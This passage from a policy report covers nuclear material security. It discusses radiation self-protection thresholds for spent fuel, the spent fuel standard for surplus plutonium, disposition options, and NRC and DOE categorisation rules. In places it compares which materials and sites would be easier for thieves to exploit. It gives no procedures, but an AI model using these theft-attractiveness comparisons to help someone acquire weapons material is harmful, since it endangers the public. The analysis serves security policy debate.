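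Halving the dose rate shortens the protected period by one half-life, or 30 years. Durán, Wyss and Jaeger (2011), in *Security Issues for Long-Term Storage of Used Fuel*, therefore give a protected period of 70 to 120 years for fuel with low burnup, meaning fuel that produced relatively little energy. Fuel with higher burnup stays above the threshold for longer.

Seventy years seemed a long time when governments expected to bury the fuel within a few decades. The United States still has no permanent repository, and in 2010 the NRC's guidance suggested planning for storage of up to 300 years. That is ten half-lives, enough to reduce 1,000 rem per hour to about 1. Low-burnup fuel that left American power stations around 1970 could start to fall below the threshold in about 2040.

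The legal effect could be large because the NRC sorts material by quantity, and two kilograms of plutonium is enough for Category I. A typical pressurised-water reactor assembly starts with about 400 kilograms of uranium, and spent fuel is roughly one percent plutonium, so a single spent assembly could contain about four kilograms of plutonium, twice the Category I threshold. Durán and her colleagues recommended in 2010 that regulators give no credit for self-protection when setting requirements for very long storage.

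### Can 100 rem per hour stop a thief?

A lethal dose of radiation may not disable a thief in time to prevent the theft. If the dose rate one metre from the fuel is 100 rem per hour, a person standing there takes five hours to receive 500 rem, which has an even chance of killing him. That will probably deter someone who wants to live, but a thief who is willing to die may still be able to act for days or weeks.

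Denton had already drawn this conclusion in 1979, when he told the commissioners that 100 rem per hour was "no longer an appropriate self-protection criterion". By then the NRC was planning for a determined, violent and properly equipped group, and he doubted that this level of radiation would deter it. He also doubted that fuel from research reactors could incapacitate anyone, because it generally gave off less than 200 rem per hour, and often less than 100.

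Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Special Nuclear Material self-protection criteria investigation* (1982) examined the question in more detail and estimated the total dose that thieves would receive from research fuel that only just met the threshold. Lyman and Kuperman report that the dose was far too low to keep the thieves from finishing. That same year, Victor Gilinsky, then an NRC commissioner, called the threshold "a meaningless number without technical justification".

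In 2005, Coates and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory studied how radiation affects a person's ability to carry out a task, and what dose would stop a thief from finishing one. According to the conference slides of Durán and colleagues, early incapacitation appears to occur in everyone who receives 2,500 rad or more. At the regulatory threshold, a person would take 25 hours to receive that dose. Coates and colleagues found that radiation significantly affects a thief within minutes only at about 10,000 rad per hour at one metre, a hundred times the threshold. They described even this as limited protection. For used research fuel at the existing threshold, they concluded that self-protection against a committed terrorist "does not exist".

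The Oak Ridge figure is less exact than it looks because it depends on how long the thief's task takes. If the task took longer, a lower dose rate could incapacitate him. But the gap between the figure and the existing rule is so wide that a moderate error would not justify the rule. Even if the right figure were 2,000 rad per hour, most research fuel would fall well short of it.

Fuel from power stations gives a higher dose than research reactor fuel, but Durán and her colleagues calculated that the dose falls below 10,000 rad per hour at one metre within the fuel's first decade out of the reactor. In a follow-up from Oak Ridge, *Characteristics and Dose Levels for Spent Reactor Fuels* (2007), Coates and Broadhead compared the two kinds of fuel and noted that research assemblies are smaller and lighter, give a lower dose and may contain more highly enriched uranium. A bomb-maker would therefore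 prefer research fuel, which has the weaker radiation barrier.

### Why the threshold survived

The NRC's own staff had rejected the number by 1979, but it was still in use thirty years later, largely because of the cost of stricter protection. Denton listed 23 research and test reactors that had permission to hold enough material for Category I. He warned that the cost of full protection would force many of them to close, and that a significantly higher threshold would have much the same effect because most of them barely met the existing one.

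The NRC announced in 1984 that it would re-examine the technical basis for the exemption, but Lyman and Kuperman found in 2002 that it had still not finished. NRC staff had proposed that reactors relying on the exemption prepare a Category I plan in case their fuel stopped qualifying, but the NRC did not adopt the proposal. According to the Durán slides, the NRC was considering a higher threshold in 2010.

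The exemption also gave operators a reason to keep their fuel radioactive. Denton thought some reactors might run solely to irradiate their fuel and keep the exemption. Williamson pointed out that this exposed staff to more radiation and would make sabotage worse. The protection would also weaken during a long shutdown, when a campus might have fewer people around to notice an intruder.

Lyman and Kuperman suggested that the government pay for better guarding at the reactors that still used HEU, and that the operators make a binding commitment to convert as soon as they could. That seems fairer than the exemption, which saved operators money but left the public with the risk.

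In *Improving RR Security*, Dalnoki-Veress (2009) modelled a common type of research assembly with 19 fuel plates. Under typical conditions, its dose rate stayed above 10 gray per hour (1,000 rad per hour) for less than five months. He therefore suggested removing irradiated fuel about five months after it leaves the reactor, or sooner if possible.

His cut-off is a compromise. He accepted that the Oak Ridge level would be more appropriate if radiation is to be an effective barrier, but under that standard research fuel would have to leave immediately. Even five months is ambitious, because recently used fuel is so radioactive that it is harder to ship, and the operator needs transport casks and a site that will accept it. Still, removal works whether or not the thief is afraid of radiation.

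### The move to 500 rad per hour

In their 2009 formula for attractiveness, Bathke and colleagues counted material as self-protecting if it gave off at least 500 rad per hour at one metre. The Los Alamos and Oak Ridge studies had already shown that the regulatory threshold of 100 rad per hour was too low to stop a determined thief. Using that threshold would have lowered the score of material that such a thief could still carry off. At 500 rad per hour, it takes one hour to receive a dose that kills half the people exposed to it, compared with five hours at 100.

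Five hundred rad per hour is still only a twentieth of the Oak Ridge level. It is better understood as a dose rate very likely to seriously harm or kill a thief than as one that would stop him. The choice of standard has a large effect on the scores. If the formula used 10,000 rad per hour, the 50-kilogram example that scored 0.97 at 500 would score 2.2 and move from the unattractive band to the highest one.

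If regulators adopted a threshold of 500, fuel would stop passing the test decades sooner. Caesium's radiation takes 30 × log2 5 years, or about 70, to fall fivefold, so power-reactor fuel that now passes for 120 years would pass for about 50. Fuel that now passes for 70 years would depend on its shorter-lived fission products to pass, and would stop passing much sooner than it does now.

### What radiation still does

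The studies undermine the claim that 100 rem per hour incapacitates a thief, but that dose rate may still deter some people. Someone who steals for money presumably wants to survive. The employee who stole HEU at Podolsk could hardly have done the same with intensely radioactive fuel. This deterrence is useful against insiders and petty thieves.

Operators were allowed to drop the wrong precautions because their fuel was irradiated. Lyman and Kuperman note that an American site under Category II rules did not need an armed response team or drills against mock attackers. Those measures are meant to stop an organised assault, and the people who would mount one are the least likely to be deterred by radiation. It would make more sense to let radiation replace some precautions against casual theft and to keep the armed response.

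Radiation also makes a theft more complicated. Denton doubted that even a determined terrorist group could obtain the equipment it would need to steal fuel from a power station without serious harm to its members. A plot that requires special equipment and more people also gives the authorities more chances to discover it. Durán, Wyss and Jaeger were developing a way to compare targets by how complicated a theft would be. For each plausible attack, analysts would rate several requirements from 1 to 5, including the number of people, their training, the availability of tools and the help needed from insiders. Most people could meet a level 1 requirement, while level 5 would typically take elite forces or state backing.

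Such a rating is harder to apply than a single dose rate and leaves more room for argument. But it accounts for a bulky assembly that has lost most of its radioactivity and is still hard to move. The National Academies panel on surplus plutonium similarly treated radiation as one barrier among several.

Radioactivity also makes stolen fuel easier to find. Even at 1 rem per hour, a hundredth of the threshold, an assembly's radiation is tens of thousands of times more intense than the natural background. This advantage lasts much longer than the others, because fuel that has just dropped to 100 rem per hour takes another 200 years to reach 1 rem per hour. How much it helps depends on whether anyone searches in the right place and whether the thieves have hidden or shielded the fuel.

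Finally, the thief or his buyer has to separate the uranium or plutonium from the fission products before using it in a weapon. The people who process the fuel may work near it for much longer than those who stole it, so a dose rate too low to interrupt the theft could still be a serious obstacle afterwards. A state with a shielded plant could manage this fairly easily, but a small group might not. The NRC partly accounts for this by requiring that the nuclear material be hard to separate from the radioactive material around it. Old fuel still needs chemical separation after its radiation has faded, though the work is less dangerous, so it remains less attractive to thieves than purified metal.

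## Bringing surplus plutonium to the spent fuel standard

Radiation alone is a weak defence against determined thieves, but spent fuel from power stations is also heavy, contains little plutonium, and requires difficult chemistry to get the plutonium out. In the 1990s, American scientists proposed giving surplus plutonium from dismantled warheads the same combination of obstacles, so that it would be roughly as hard to obtain and use as the plutonium in ordinary spent fuel. This target is called the *spent fuel standard*. The United States has since adopted several disposal plans but completed none.

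### Why blending does not work

After the Cold War, Brent Scowcroft, national security adviser to the first President Bush, asked a committee of scientists what to do with the plutonium from retired warheads. In its report, the National Academy of Sciences' *Management and Disposition of Excess Weapons Plutonium* (1994), the committee expected the United States and Russia each to have at least 50 tonnes of surplus plutonium, and called the surplus nuclear material "a clear and present danger" to security.

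Plutonium has no plentiful isotope that can be mixed in to make it unsuitable for weapons, as uranium-238 can for HEU. Plutonium-242 would be hard to use in a weapon but, like plutonium-238, is rare. The owner can therefore only dilute plutonium chemically, which a thief with the right skills can reverse.

Plutonium and HEU also differ in commercial value. The United States agreed to pay Russia $11.9 billion for the fuel made from 500 tonnes of HEU. Plutonium has no comparable market. Fuel made from it costs more than uranium fuel even if the plutonium is free, because plutonium is toxic and the factories that handle it need heavy security. A government therefore has to pay somebody to take its plutonium, so the programme depends on legislators continuing to fund it.

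The committee also found that the risks from weapons-grade and reactor-grade plutonium differ only slightly once the plutonium is separated. The difference in risk between separated plutonium and plutonium still inside spent fuel is much larger. This suggested that the owner should worry more about the material around the plutonium than about its isotopes.

### A floor and a ceiling

According to the opening chapter of the National Academies' 1994 report, the committee wanted surplus plutonium to become "roughly as inaccessible for weapons use" as the larger stock in civilian spent fuel. This standard is a minimum, because weapons plutonium that stayed easier to use than that would need special protection indefinitely.

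The standard also sets a limit on how much protection is worth adding. The world already had far more plutonium in spent fuel than in surplus warheads, and power stations were adding 60 to 70 tonnes a year. Once the weapons plutonium was as hard to use as the plutonium in spent fuel, making it even harder to use would leave most of the danger in place. The committee considered more drastic measures, including launching the plutonium into space and diluting it in the ocean, but thought they made sense only if governments were willing to treat all civilian plutonium the same way.

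Rough numbers support the argument. The National Academies panel that clarified the standard in 2000 expected more than 1,000 tonnes of civilian plutonium in spent fuel between 2000 and 2030. Adding 50 tonnes from each country would increase that by no more than a tenth, and a thief who wanted spent fuel would already have many places to look.

The ceiling was also meant to prevent delay. Plutonium remains separated while it is stored, and the panel warned that waiting to meet a higher standard would add to the risk.

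But spent fuel varies a lot, and it gets easier to process as its radioactivity fades. The scientists chose fuel 20 to 30 years out of the reactor as the benchmark because they expected most of the surplus to go through disposal between 2000 and 2030. During that period, the world's spent fuel would range from newly discharged to several decades old, with 20 to 30 years near the middle. A benchmark based on newly discharged fuel would have been much stricter, and most civilian spent fuel would not have met it.

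An advantage of the spent fuel standard is that spent fuel and material made to match it become less radioactive at the same rate, provided both get their radiation from caesium-137. A block of radioactive glass that gives off two thirds as much radiation as a fuel assembly today will still give off about two thirds as much in a century. Both will be much easier to approach by then, so the standard does not guarantee any fixed level of safety.

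### Judging the item and not the vault

The original wording left the meaning of "roughly" open to dispute, so the 2000 panel set out a method. An analyst first identifies the smallest item that thieves could remove without cutting, melting or dissolving it on a scale that only the owner state could manage. For ordinary spent fuel, this is a single fuel assembly. The analyst then considers only *intrinsic* barriers, the obstacles that belong to the item itself.

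Vaults, fences, alarms and guards do not count toward the standard. Neither does an ordinary transport cask, because someone could remove its lid within minutes. A container can count if its design makes the contents much harder to remove, but then the analyst has to assess the container and its contents together.

The National Academies panel defended this rule by arguing that if guards and vaults counted, plain plutonium ingots would meet the standard whenever they were guarded well enough, and so would intact *pits*, the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons. The standard would then no longer require anyone to change the material. The panel added that the United States would never accept ingots in a Russian vault as a permanent answer, however good the vault was.

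It had two further reasons for insisting on intrinsic barriers. Guards and alarms are less reliable than the properties of the material, and their reliability is harder to prove to others. They also do little to stop the state that owns the plutonium from taking it back, so a country that alters the plutonium itself gives a much stronger sign that it intends to keep its disarmament promises.

The panel also insisted that meeting the standard is necessary but not sufficient. Spent fuel still needs guards because it can be stolen and used, so plutonium that matches it needs guards too. As radiation fades and more people learn to process spent fuel, the panel wanted these outer protections to become stronger, ending with burial in a monitored repository.

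Even if the final product meets the spent fuel standard, turning plutonium metal into fuel or glass can make theft easier for a time, as downblending can. For this period, the 1994 committee proposed a second rule, the *stored weapons standard*, under which owners would guard the plutonium as much like intact nuclear weapons as possible until they had finished treating it.

### Eleven obstacles

The panel divided a theft into acquiring the material, separating the plutonium, and using it in a weapon. It listed eleven obstacles across these stages and rated how much each would matter against the owner state, thieves working for another state, and thieves working for a small group.

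| Stage | Obstacle | Recovery by the owner state | Theft for another state | Theft for a small group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | Weight and bulk of the item | None to low | Moderate | Moderate |
| Acquisition | Low concentration of plutonium | None to low | High | High |
| Acquisition | Radiation | Low | Moderate | Moderate |
| Acquisition | Difficulty of reducing the load on site | None to low | High | High |
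| Acquisition | Heat, radiation and other signs that aid detection | None to moderate | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| Separation | Difficulty of taking the item apart | Low | Low to moderate | Moderate |
| Separation | Difficulty of the chemistry | Low | Moderate to high | High |
| Separation | Amount of material to process | Low to moderate | Moderate to high | High |
| Separation | Hazards to the people doing it | Low | Moderate | Moderate |
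| Separation | Signs that aid detection | None to moderate | Moderate to high | High |
| Use | Isotopes unlike those of weapons-grade plutonium | Moderate | Moderate | Low |

The National Academies panel rated radiation as only a "moderate" barrier against thieves. Even the most radioactive items would not immediately disable thieves who took modest precautions, and some thieves, or the people who sent them, might not care about the dose. This fits the later Oak Ridge finding that radiation at the regulatory threshold does not stop a committed thief.

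Low concentration got a "high" rating because it increases the size of the whole operation. If plutonium makes up 1 percent of the material, 10 kilograms of it come with about 990 kilograms of something else. Low concentration also hinders thieves who are willing to die, and it does not weaken as a barrier with age.

The ratings against the owner state are mostly low because it has the plants, the staff and free access to the material. Its main difficulty would be recovering the plutonium without other countries noticing. The isotopic mixture is the only obstacle that matters more to states than to a small group, which would probably settle for a poor weapon.

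Ten of the eleven obstacles come before anyone has a piece of purified plutonium, so the table covers much of what Bathke and colleagues' formula leaves out. But the ratings are the panel's opinions, and it used only four grades to avoid suggesting more precision than it had. The panel also considered writing a formula for the standard but decided this would be very difficult and perhaps undesirable, because a form of plutonium can be worse than spent fuel in one respect and better in another.

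### Fuel, glass and cans

The 1994 committee preferred two methods. The owner could mix plutonium oxide with uranium oxide to make *mixed-oxide fuel*, burn it once in a power reactor, and dispose of the spent fuel without reprocessing it. Or the owner could *immobilise* the plutonium by sealing it in large blocks of glass with highly radioactive waste. The committee thought burying the plutonium in deep boreholes might prove comparably attractive, but researchers had studied this method less.

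The National Academies' *Evaluating Pu Disposition Forms Against the Standard* compares the products of these methods with 30-year-old spent fuel from ordinary American reactors. It assumes most of the products would be 10 years old at the time of the comparison.

| Final form | Weight of one item | Plutonium content | Dose rate at 1 metre | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary spent fuel | 250–670 kg | About 1% | 500–800 rem per hour | The yardstick |
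| Spent mixed-oxide fuel, ordinary reactor | 250–670 kg | 2–3% | 1,000–1,500 rem per hour | Meets the standard |
| Spent mixed-oxide fuel, CANDU reactor | 24 kg | 1.4% | About 50 rem per hour | Fails |
| The same, 40 modified assemblies in a welded rack | About 1,000 kg | 1.8% | About 700 rem per hour | Marginal |
| Plutonium mixed into radioactive glass | 2,200 kg | 1.3% | About a third of a fuel assembly's, measured at the surface after 30 years | Meets the standard |
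| Cans of plutonium inside radioactive glass | About 2,500 kg | About 1% | About 500 rem per hour | Depends on further tests |

Mixed-oxide fuel from an ordinary reactor met the standard even though it contains two to three times as much plutonium as the spent fuel it was compared with. It was worse on two of the eleven obstacles, the concentration of plutonium and the amount of material a thief would have to process. It was better on two others, because it gives off more signs that would help the authorities detect a theft and its higher plutonium content makes an accidental chain reaction more likely during processing. The panel judged it comparable on the remaining seven. Weighing the two losses against the two gains by importance, the panel found a difference of about half a grade, which it considered small enough to ignore.

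That average covers all three threats, and the result is less favourable for theft alone. If "none" counts as 0, "low" as 1, "moderate" as 2 and "high" as 3, with ranges at their midpoints, the losses and gains are equal against the owner state. The losses outweigh the gains by half a grade against theft for another state, and by three quarters of a grade against theft for a small group. The verdict is still reasonable, because the panel required only rough equality, but a reader concerned mainly with terrorists should be less comfortable with it than the panel was.

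Burning plutonium in a reactor does not always bring it to the spent fuel standard, as the Canadian CANDU reactor shows. Its fuel assemblies are about half a metre long and a tenth of the weight of the lightest American ones, and the spent fuel gives off about half the radiation that regulators require for self-protection. The panel found no advantages to offset these weaknesses. Welding 40 modified assemblies into a rack would raise the result to marginal, because thieves would have to handle a one-tonne object, but nobody had worked on that idea since a 1995 study.

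The original glass option, which mixed the plutonium into the glass itself, met the spent fuel standard more easily. Each block's radiation barrier was about a third as strong as a spent fuel assembly's, but the block weighed about three times as much. The plutonium was still weapons-grade, which the panel accepted because plutonium from spent fuel can also be made into weapons.

DOE then replaced the plan to mix plutonium directly into the glass with a cheaper one. Direct mixing would have meant redesigning equipment at the Savannah River Site and delaying treatment of the waste already there. DOE instead planned to seal the plutonium in ceramic discs, put the discs in cans, and pour radioactive glass around the cans inside a large steel canister. The ceramic would be cheaper to manufacture because it would contain no fission products.

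This separated the plutonium from the material meant to protect it. If thieves could remove the cans at the site, they could leave most of the weight and nearly all the radiation behind. The designers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory thought their latest version was highly resistant to such removal, but the panel heard a range of opinions. The panel made its approval depend on analysis and tests of that resistance, and on whether additives could make later processing easier to detect.

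The radiation barrier also depended on a separate programme to extract caesium-137 from liquid waste at Savannah River. The estimate of 500 rem per hour assumed that this programme could supply enough caesium, but the extraction process had failed, and a replacement was unlikely to be ready before about 2010. Without caesium, the canister would still be heavy, but people could approach the weapons-grade plutonium inside it quite safely.

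The panel rated the cans "much worse" than spent fuel on isotopic composition, but according to its table, this hardly matters when the threat is a small group. The deciding factor for theft was whether the plutonium would stay inside the glass.

### From mixed-oxide fuel to dilution

The American disposal programme began with the Department of Energy's *Record of Decision* (1997), which covered secure storage and a strategy for disposing of the surplus. In June 2000, the United States and Russia agreed to dispose of 34 tonnes of plutonium each. According to the National Academies' *Background*, Russia was to turn all 34 of its tonnes into mixed-oxide fuel, while the United States was to turn 25.5 tonnes into fuel and immobilise the other 8.5.

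The 1994 committee had recommended pursuing both methods in parallel in case one ran into trouble. By November 2017, however, the official American plan relied on mixed-oxide fuel, and the factory to make it was still under construction at Savannah River. The government cancelled the factory in May 2018. Opponents of current plutonium policy put the loss at about $7 billion in the South Carolina Environmental Law Project's *Public Interest Groups Warn National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) on Plutonium Giveaway* (2026). The 1994 committee had expected all its recommendations together to cost several billion dollars at most.

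The government is now converting the unfinished factory, which was intended to turn weapons plutonium into fuel, to make plutonium pits for new warheads. In October 2026, NNSA set a cost baseline of $23.5 billion for the main building, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA sets $23.5 billion baseline for SRPPF main building* (2026).

DOE replaced its mixed-oxide fuel plan with one called *dilute and dispose*. Workers would mix the plutonium with other materials, pack it as waste and send it to the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP), a repository in a salt formation in New Mexico. Congress asked for an independent assessment, which the National Academies published as *Review of the Department of Energy's Plans for Disposal of Surplus Plutonium* (2020).

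Robert Dynes, the physicist who chaired the review, wrote that at first he thought judging whether DOE could scale up a process it already used would be fairly simple. He concluded that the plan was technically feasible but difficult for other reasons. It involved four DOE sites and would take more than 30 years. WIPP had limited space, and DOE changed its method of calculating that space during the review. The new work on pits would also affect three of the four sites.

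Dynes also wrote that the plan did not meet the requirements of the agreement with Russia. Russia suspended that agreement in 2016 and withdrew from it in 2025, so the United States no longer has to satisfy Russia. It is still an open question how well dilution protects the plutonium.

Dilution does poorly under the 2000 panel's rules. The mixture contains no fission products, so it has no radiation barrier comparable to spent fuel's. The plutonium also keeps its original isotopes. Its low concentration and the chemistry needed to reverse the mixing are obstacles to thieves, but most of the plan's security comes from burying the waste deep underground. A repository is an engineered barrier, so it counts no more than a vault under the panel's rules.

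The plan may still be a good one, because the panel used intrinsic barriers to assess only one part of security. A small group would find it extremely difficult to reach a container deep in a closed salt repository. The American government could dig the container up again, but that would worry a country that wanted proof of disarmament more than it would worry a country that feared theft.

Thieves would have their best chance before burial, while the diluted plutonium was in storage or on the road. It would lack the radiation that protects spent fuel, so guards would have to compensate. But the plan avoided building a complicated factory, and each container would become harder to steal as soon as workers diluted its contents. A plan that falls somewhat short of the standard but gets the plutonium underground probably protects it better than a compliant plan that never produces any fuel.

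### The turn to reactor fuel

On May 23, 2025, President Trump ordered DOE to end its dilute-and-dispose programme and offer surplus plutonium to industry as fuel for advanced reactors. The order made an exception for DOE's legal obligations to South Carolina, which require the department to speed up the removal of plutonium from the state. ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) puts the Savannah River plutonium in the programme at 13.1 tonnes, none of it in pits.

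Even that exception may shrink. The Department of Energy's *FY 2026 Congressional Justification* (2025) makes funding for plutonium disposal depend on further analysis of whether industry could use the plutonium held in South Carolina. It proposes closing any part of the programme that is no longer necessary and spending the money on other work under the order.

In March 2026, DOE decided to restart HB-Line, a plutonium facility on top of H Canyon, the Savannah River separations plant that also recovers uranium for HALEU. The restarted facility is meant to recycle surplus plutonium so that industry can make mixed-oxide fuel, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE’s Office of Environmental Management Restarts One-of-a-Kind Facility in South Carolina* (2026). The restart will take several years. Nuclear News' *Return of the HB Line at SRS* (2026) reports that DOE expects HB-Line to help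 the site finish disposing of its plutonium 10 to 13 years sooner and at lower cost.

DOE also chose five companies that might receive nearly 20 tonnes of the surplus: Exodys Energy, Flibe Energy, Oklo, SHINE Technologies and Standard Nuclear. Negotiations began on May 27, 2026, and were continuing on June 22, when the Department of Energy (2026) described the programme. At that stage, DOE was only exploring whether the plutonium could be made into fuel or used in reactor research. In September, opponents were still objecting to the planned transfer.

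Those opponents want a public environmental review first. On September 8, the South Carolina Environmental Law Project (2026) wrote to the energy secretary and the head of NNSA on behalf of two watchdog groups and a man who lives near Savannah River. It argued that the government was "radically changing course" without the study that federal law requires, and asked for a reply within 30 days. The threat of a lawsuit is credible because the same lawyers have already forced NNSA to prepare a nationwide review of its plans for making plutonium pits.

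### The argument over the new policy

DOE's case is mainly economic. Josh Jarrell, the official in charge of the nuclear fuel cycle, called the surplus a "multi-billion-dollar financial drain on taxpayers" that could become an energy asset. Under the programme, the companies would pay to design, build, run and eventually dismantle any processing plants. They must also submit detailed plans for the plutonium's safety, security, transport and final disposal. DOE promises binding safeguards, continuous monitoring and independent oversight.

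The 1994 committee had rejected the energy argument, writing that the plutonium's value as fuel was small compared with the security at stake and should not be central to the decision. The entire expected Russian and American surplus would have supplied the world's reactors for only a few months, so 20 tonnes would supply them for only weeks.

That comparison may be somewhat unfair today. The committee assumed that reactor owners could buy cheap and plentiful uranium fuel, but developers of advanced reactors now compete for a small supply of HALEU. Twenty tonnes of plutonium could matter a lot to a handful of small new reactors, even if it is negligible for the industry as a whole. The companies would still have to raise the money for expensive factories to turn it into fuel.

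Critics doubt that this will work. Kovac (2026), in *Trump plan to give start-ups plutonium harvested from Cold War–era nuclear weapons*, points out that no operating American reactor is built for plutonium fuel. Scott Roecker of the Nuclear Threat Initiative told him that France subsidises its programme and that Japan has spent billions on one that has yet to start operating. Daniel Speyer, who teaches nuclear power plant systems at New York University, was not convinced that start-ups could store plutonium properly.

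*U.S. Selects Companies for Controversial Plutonium Transfer* (Clarke, 2026) reports a diplomatic objection from three Democratic members of Congress, Ed Markey, Don Beyer and John Garamendi. They complained that the United States has discouraged other countries from reprocessing plutonium since the 1970s and would now be doing it at home. Ernest Moniz, a former energy secretary, similarly warned that plutonium fuel could encourage countries without nuclear weapons to develop technology useful for making them. The same complaint came up over the HEU experiment in Idaho, and it is stronger here because the amounts are much larger.

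Opponents also point to a possible conflict of interest. Energy Secretary Chris Wright used to sit on the board of Oklo, one of the five companies. He sold his shares before taking office, according to Clarke. The possible conflict is a reason for outside scrutiny of the selection, but it does not affect how attractive the plutonium would be to thieves.

Theft is mainly a concern before the fuel enters a reactor. Twenty tonnes is about 10,000 times the 2 kilograms that put plutonium in Category I. If thieves look for the weakest site, as Bunn argued, moving this material from a few federal sites to several company sites could raise the risk even if most companies guard it well. The stored weapons standard would require each company to protect plutonium roughly as the military protects warheads, which would be very expensive for a start-up. DOE could reduce the problem by keeping the plutonium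 and the fuel factory at a federal site until the fuel was ready to use.

Supporters of the policy have one good security argument, which is that a reactor can give plutonium a radiation barrier and change its mix of isotopes, while dilution does neither. If the companies burned the plutonium once and disposed of the spent fuel, the result might meet the 2000 panel's standard, which dilute and dispose does not meet.

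But the panel approved mixed-oxide fuel only for ordinary power reactors, and it passed partly because their fuel assemblies are large. The CANDU verdict shows that fuel made with the same plutonium can fail the standard if it is used in a different reactor. Each new reactor design would need its own assessment, based on the size of the spent fuel items, how radioactive they are and how much plutonium they still contain.

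Reprocessing would be a more serious departure from the 1994 plan, which called for using the fuel once. One of the new programme's stated aims is to encourage American recycling technology. If a company recycles its spent fuel in a way that separates the plutonium, it removes the barriers the reactor added, and the plutonium has to be guarded as weapons material again. DOE could prevent this by making single use a condition of every transfer.

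## Setting the level of guarding for less attractive material

An owner who dilutes or removes weapons-usable material usually hopes to spend less on guarding what remains. In the United States, the saving depends partly on who regulates the site. DOE relaxes its requirements when the material's form would make it hard to use in a weapon. The NRC looks mainly at type and quantity, so a company may have to guard a dilute mixture as closely as pure metal.

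### How a lower category reduces the guard

The material's category determines what the guards have to achieve. GAO described the requirements for Category I, the highest, in a 2009 report on Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a weapons laboratory in California that held plutonium and HEU in that category. Livermore had to show that its guards could defeat an attacking force whose size and abilities DOE sets in a classified policy. It staged a full mock attack every year and smaller tests every quarter.

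The NRC expects much less of a site with Category II material. Under a procedure from the NRC (2024), inspectors check that the site would detect an intruder or a removal of material early enough, given the harm a thief could do with what was stolen. A site can do much of this with alarms, locks and a reliable line to the police.

The argument for guarding less attractive material more lightly is that a thief would take longer to process it, which gives the police time to find it. But this relies heavily on the search, which Bunn thought a poor substitute for preventing theft.

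The product of probabilities introduced at the start shows how far a site can safely reduce its guarding. Suppose a full guard force holds a thief's chance of stealing the material to 2 percent, and a thief who succeeds has a 40 percent chance of making a working bomb. The combined chance is 0.8 percent. If a lighter guard raises the chance of theft to 10 percent, the change to the material has to cut the chance of making a bomb to 8 percent or less to keep the public as safe as before. These numbers are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones well, but a reviewer can at least ask whether the change to the material reduces the chance of a bomb enough to offset the higher chance of theft.

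### Plutonium oxide and fresh mixed-oxide fuel

*The Application of materials attractiveness in a graded approach*, a paper from Livermore, Los Alamos and NNSA, proposes four levels of attractiveness, each with a minimum security strategy. For example, it rates pure plutonium oxide high and fresh mixed-oxide fuel low. Theft of a Category I quantity of either would be a major incident, but theft of the oxide would be substantially worse, because turning the fuel into a weapon would take much more time and a more complex process.

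The fresh assembly that King and colleagues described contains about 28 kilograms of plutonium. The same amount of plutonium as pure oxide would be far easier to carry:

| | Pure plutonium oxide | Fresh mixed-oxide assembly |
|---|---|---|
| Total weight | About 32 kg | About 660 kg |
| Share of plutonium by weight | 88 percent | About 4 percent |
| Proposed attractiveness | High | Low |
| NRC category | I | I |
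| DOE category | I | II |

The NRC's rules treat the two alike because they count only the plutonium, and 28 kilograms is 14 times the Category I threshold.

### Type and quantity, or attractiveness

In *Material Categorization and Future Fuel Cycle Facility Security-Related Rulemaking* (2009), a paper for the agency's commissioners, NRC staff objected that 5 kilograms of HEU metal and 5 kilograms of HEU scattered through a railcar of contaminated soil were in the same category. Companies with material like the soil had to request exemptions. Each request took time, and the decisions often involved classified information, so the public could not see why one site had lighter protection than another.

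Only DOE's own secure fleet could carry Category I material, so the rules also kept power companies from hiring commercial carriers for fresh mixed-oxide fuel. The staff expected the fuel to drop to Category II or III if the rules accounted for its low plutonium concentration and the difficulty of carrying off an assembly.

Grading by attractiveness can also influence how companies design their plants. Under the existing rules, a company planning a reprocessing plant would make it as small as possible, because most of it would need Category I protection. If diluted material fell into a lower category, the company could keep its material dilute throughout and pay for a larger building but fewer guards. This is probably the best reason for the change, since owners have no incentive to dilute plutonium under a rule that ignores dilution.

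Rules based only on the type and quantity of material can be too lax as well as too strict. The NRC's categories omit neptunium and americium, two other elements that form in reactors. The NRC staff wanted large quantities of these elements protected similarly to comparable amounts of HEU, and DOE already protects them.

In practice, the two agencies differ less than their tables do. The NRC explains that its staff already consider the attractiveness of the material when they review a site's security plan, and can add conditions to the site's licence. The disadvantage is that an applicant cannot know the conditions before negotiating them.

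DOE's approach has a different weakness because it relies more on judgment. Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico kept a research reactor whose fuel is 21.5 percent uranium oxide, enriched to 35 percent, in a ceramic of beryllium oxide. A strict reading of DOE's manual put the fuel in Category I, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Categorization of HEU fuel at Sandia* (2010), but Sandia put it in Category III because it contained so little uranium.

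The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Removal of Categories I and II Special Nuclear Material* found that the method behind that rating appeared in no DOE directive and urged the department to adopt the method formally, though it did not call the rating wrong. Its concern about the method is reasonable, because a site that saves money from a lower rating should not be able to choose the method that produces it.

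### The NRC's unfinished rule

In 2010 the commissioners partly approved the staff's plan to bring attractiveness into the rules. The staff published a draft of the regulatory basis, the technical and legal case, in 2014 and a final version in April 2015. In *Rulemaking Activities for Enhanced Security of Special Nuclear Material*, Harris and Rivers (2016) said the proposed rule would give the same material equivalent protection at any kind of facility.

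The plan used a *dilution factor*, the weight of uranium-235, uranium-233 and plutonium divided by the weight of everything a thief could not separate from it mechanically. Reed (2022), in *Enhanced Security for Special Nuclear Material*, gives three levels:

| Level | Uranium-235 | Plutonium or uranium-233 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-dilute | 20 percent or more | 10 percent or more |
| Moderately dilute | 1 to 20 percent | 1 to 10 percent |
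| Highly dilute | Below 1 percent | Below 1 percent |

Fresh mixed-oxide fuel, at about 4 percent plutonium, would be moderately dilute. So would Sandia's fuel if the NRC regulated it. That fuel is 21.5 percent uranium oxide by weight, uranium oxide is about 88 percent uranium, and 35 percent of the uranium is uranium-235, so uranium-235 makes up about 6.6 percent of the fuel (0.215 × 0.88 × 0.35).

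The factor is easy to calculate, but it treats isotopic and chemical dilution alike. Reed (2023), in *Status Update on SECY Option Paper*, stressed that the factor is based on weight percent, not enrichment. For example, two mixtures could each contain 15 percent uranium-235 by weight, one made with uranium enriched to 30 percent and the other with uranium enriched to 93 percent. Both would be moderately dilute, but a thief could extract weapons-grade uranium from the second by chemistry alone. A better rule would set a stricter limit for the second mixture.

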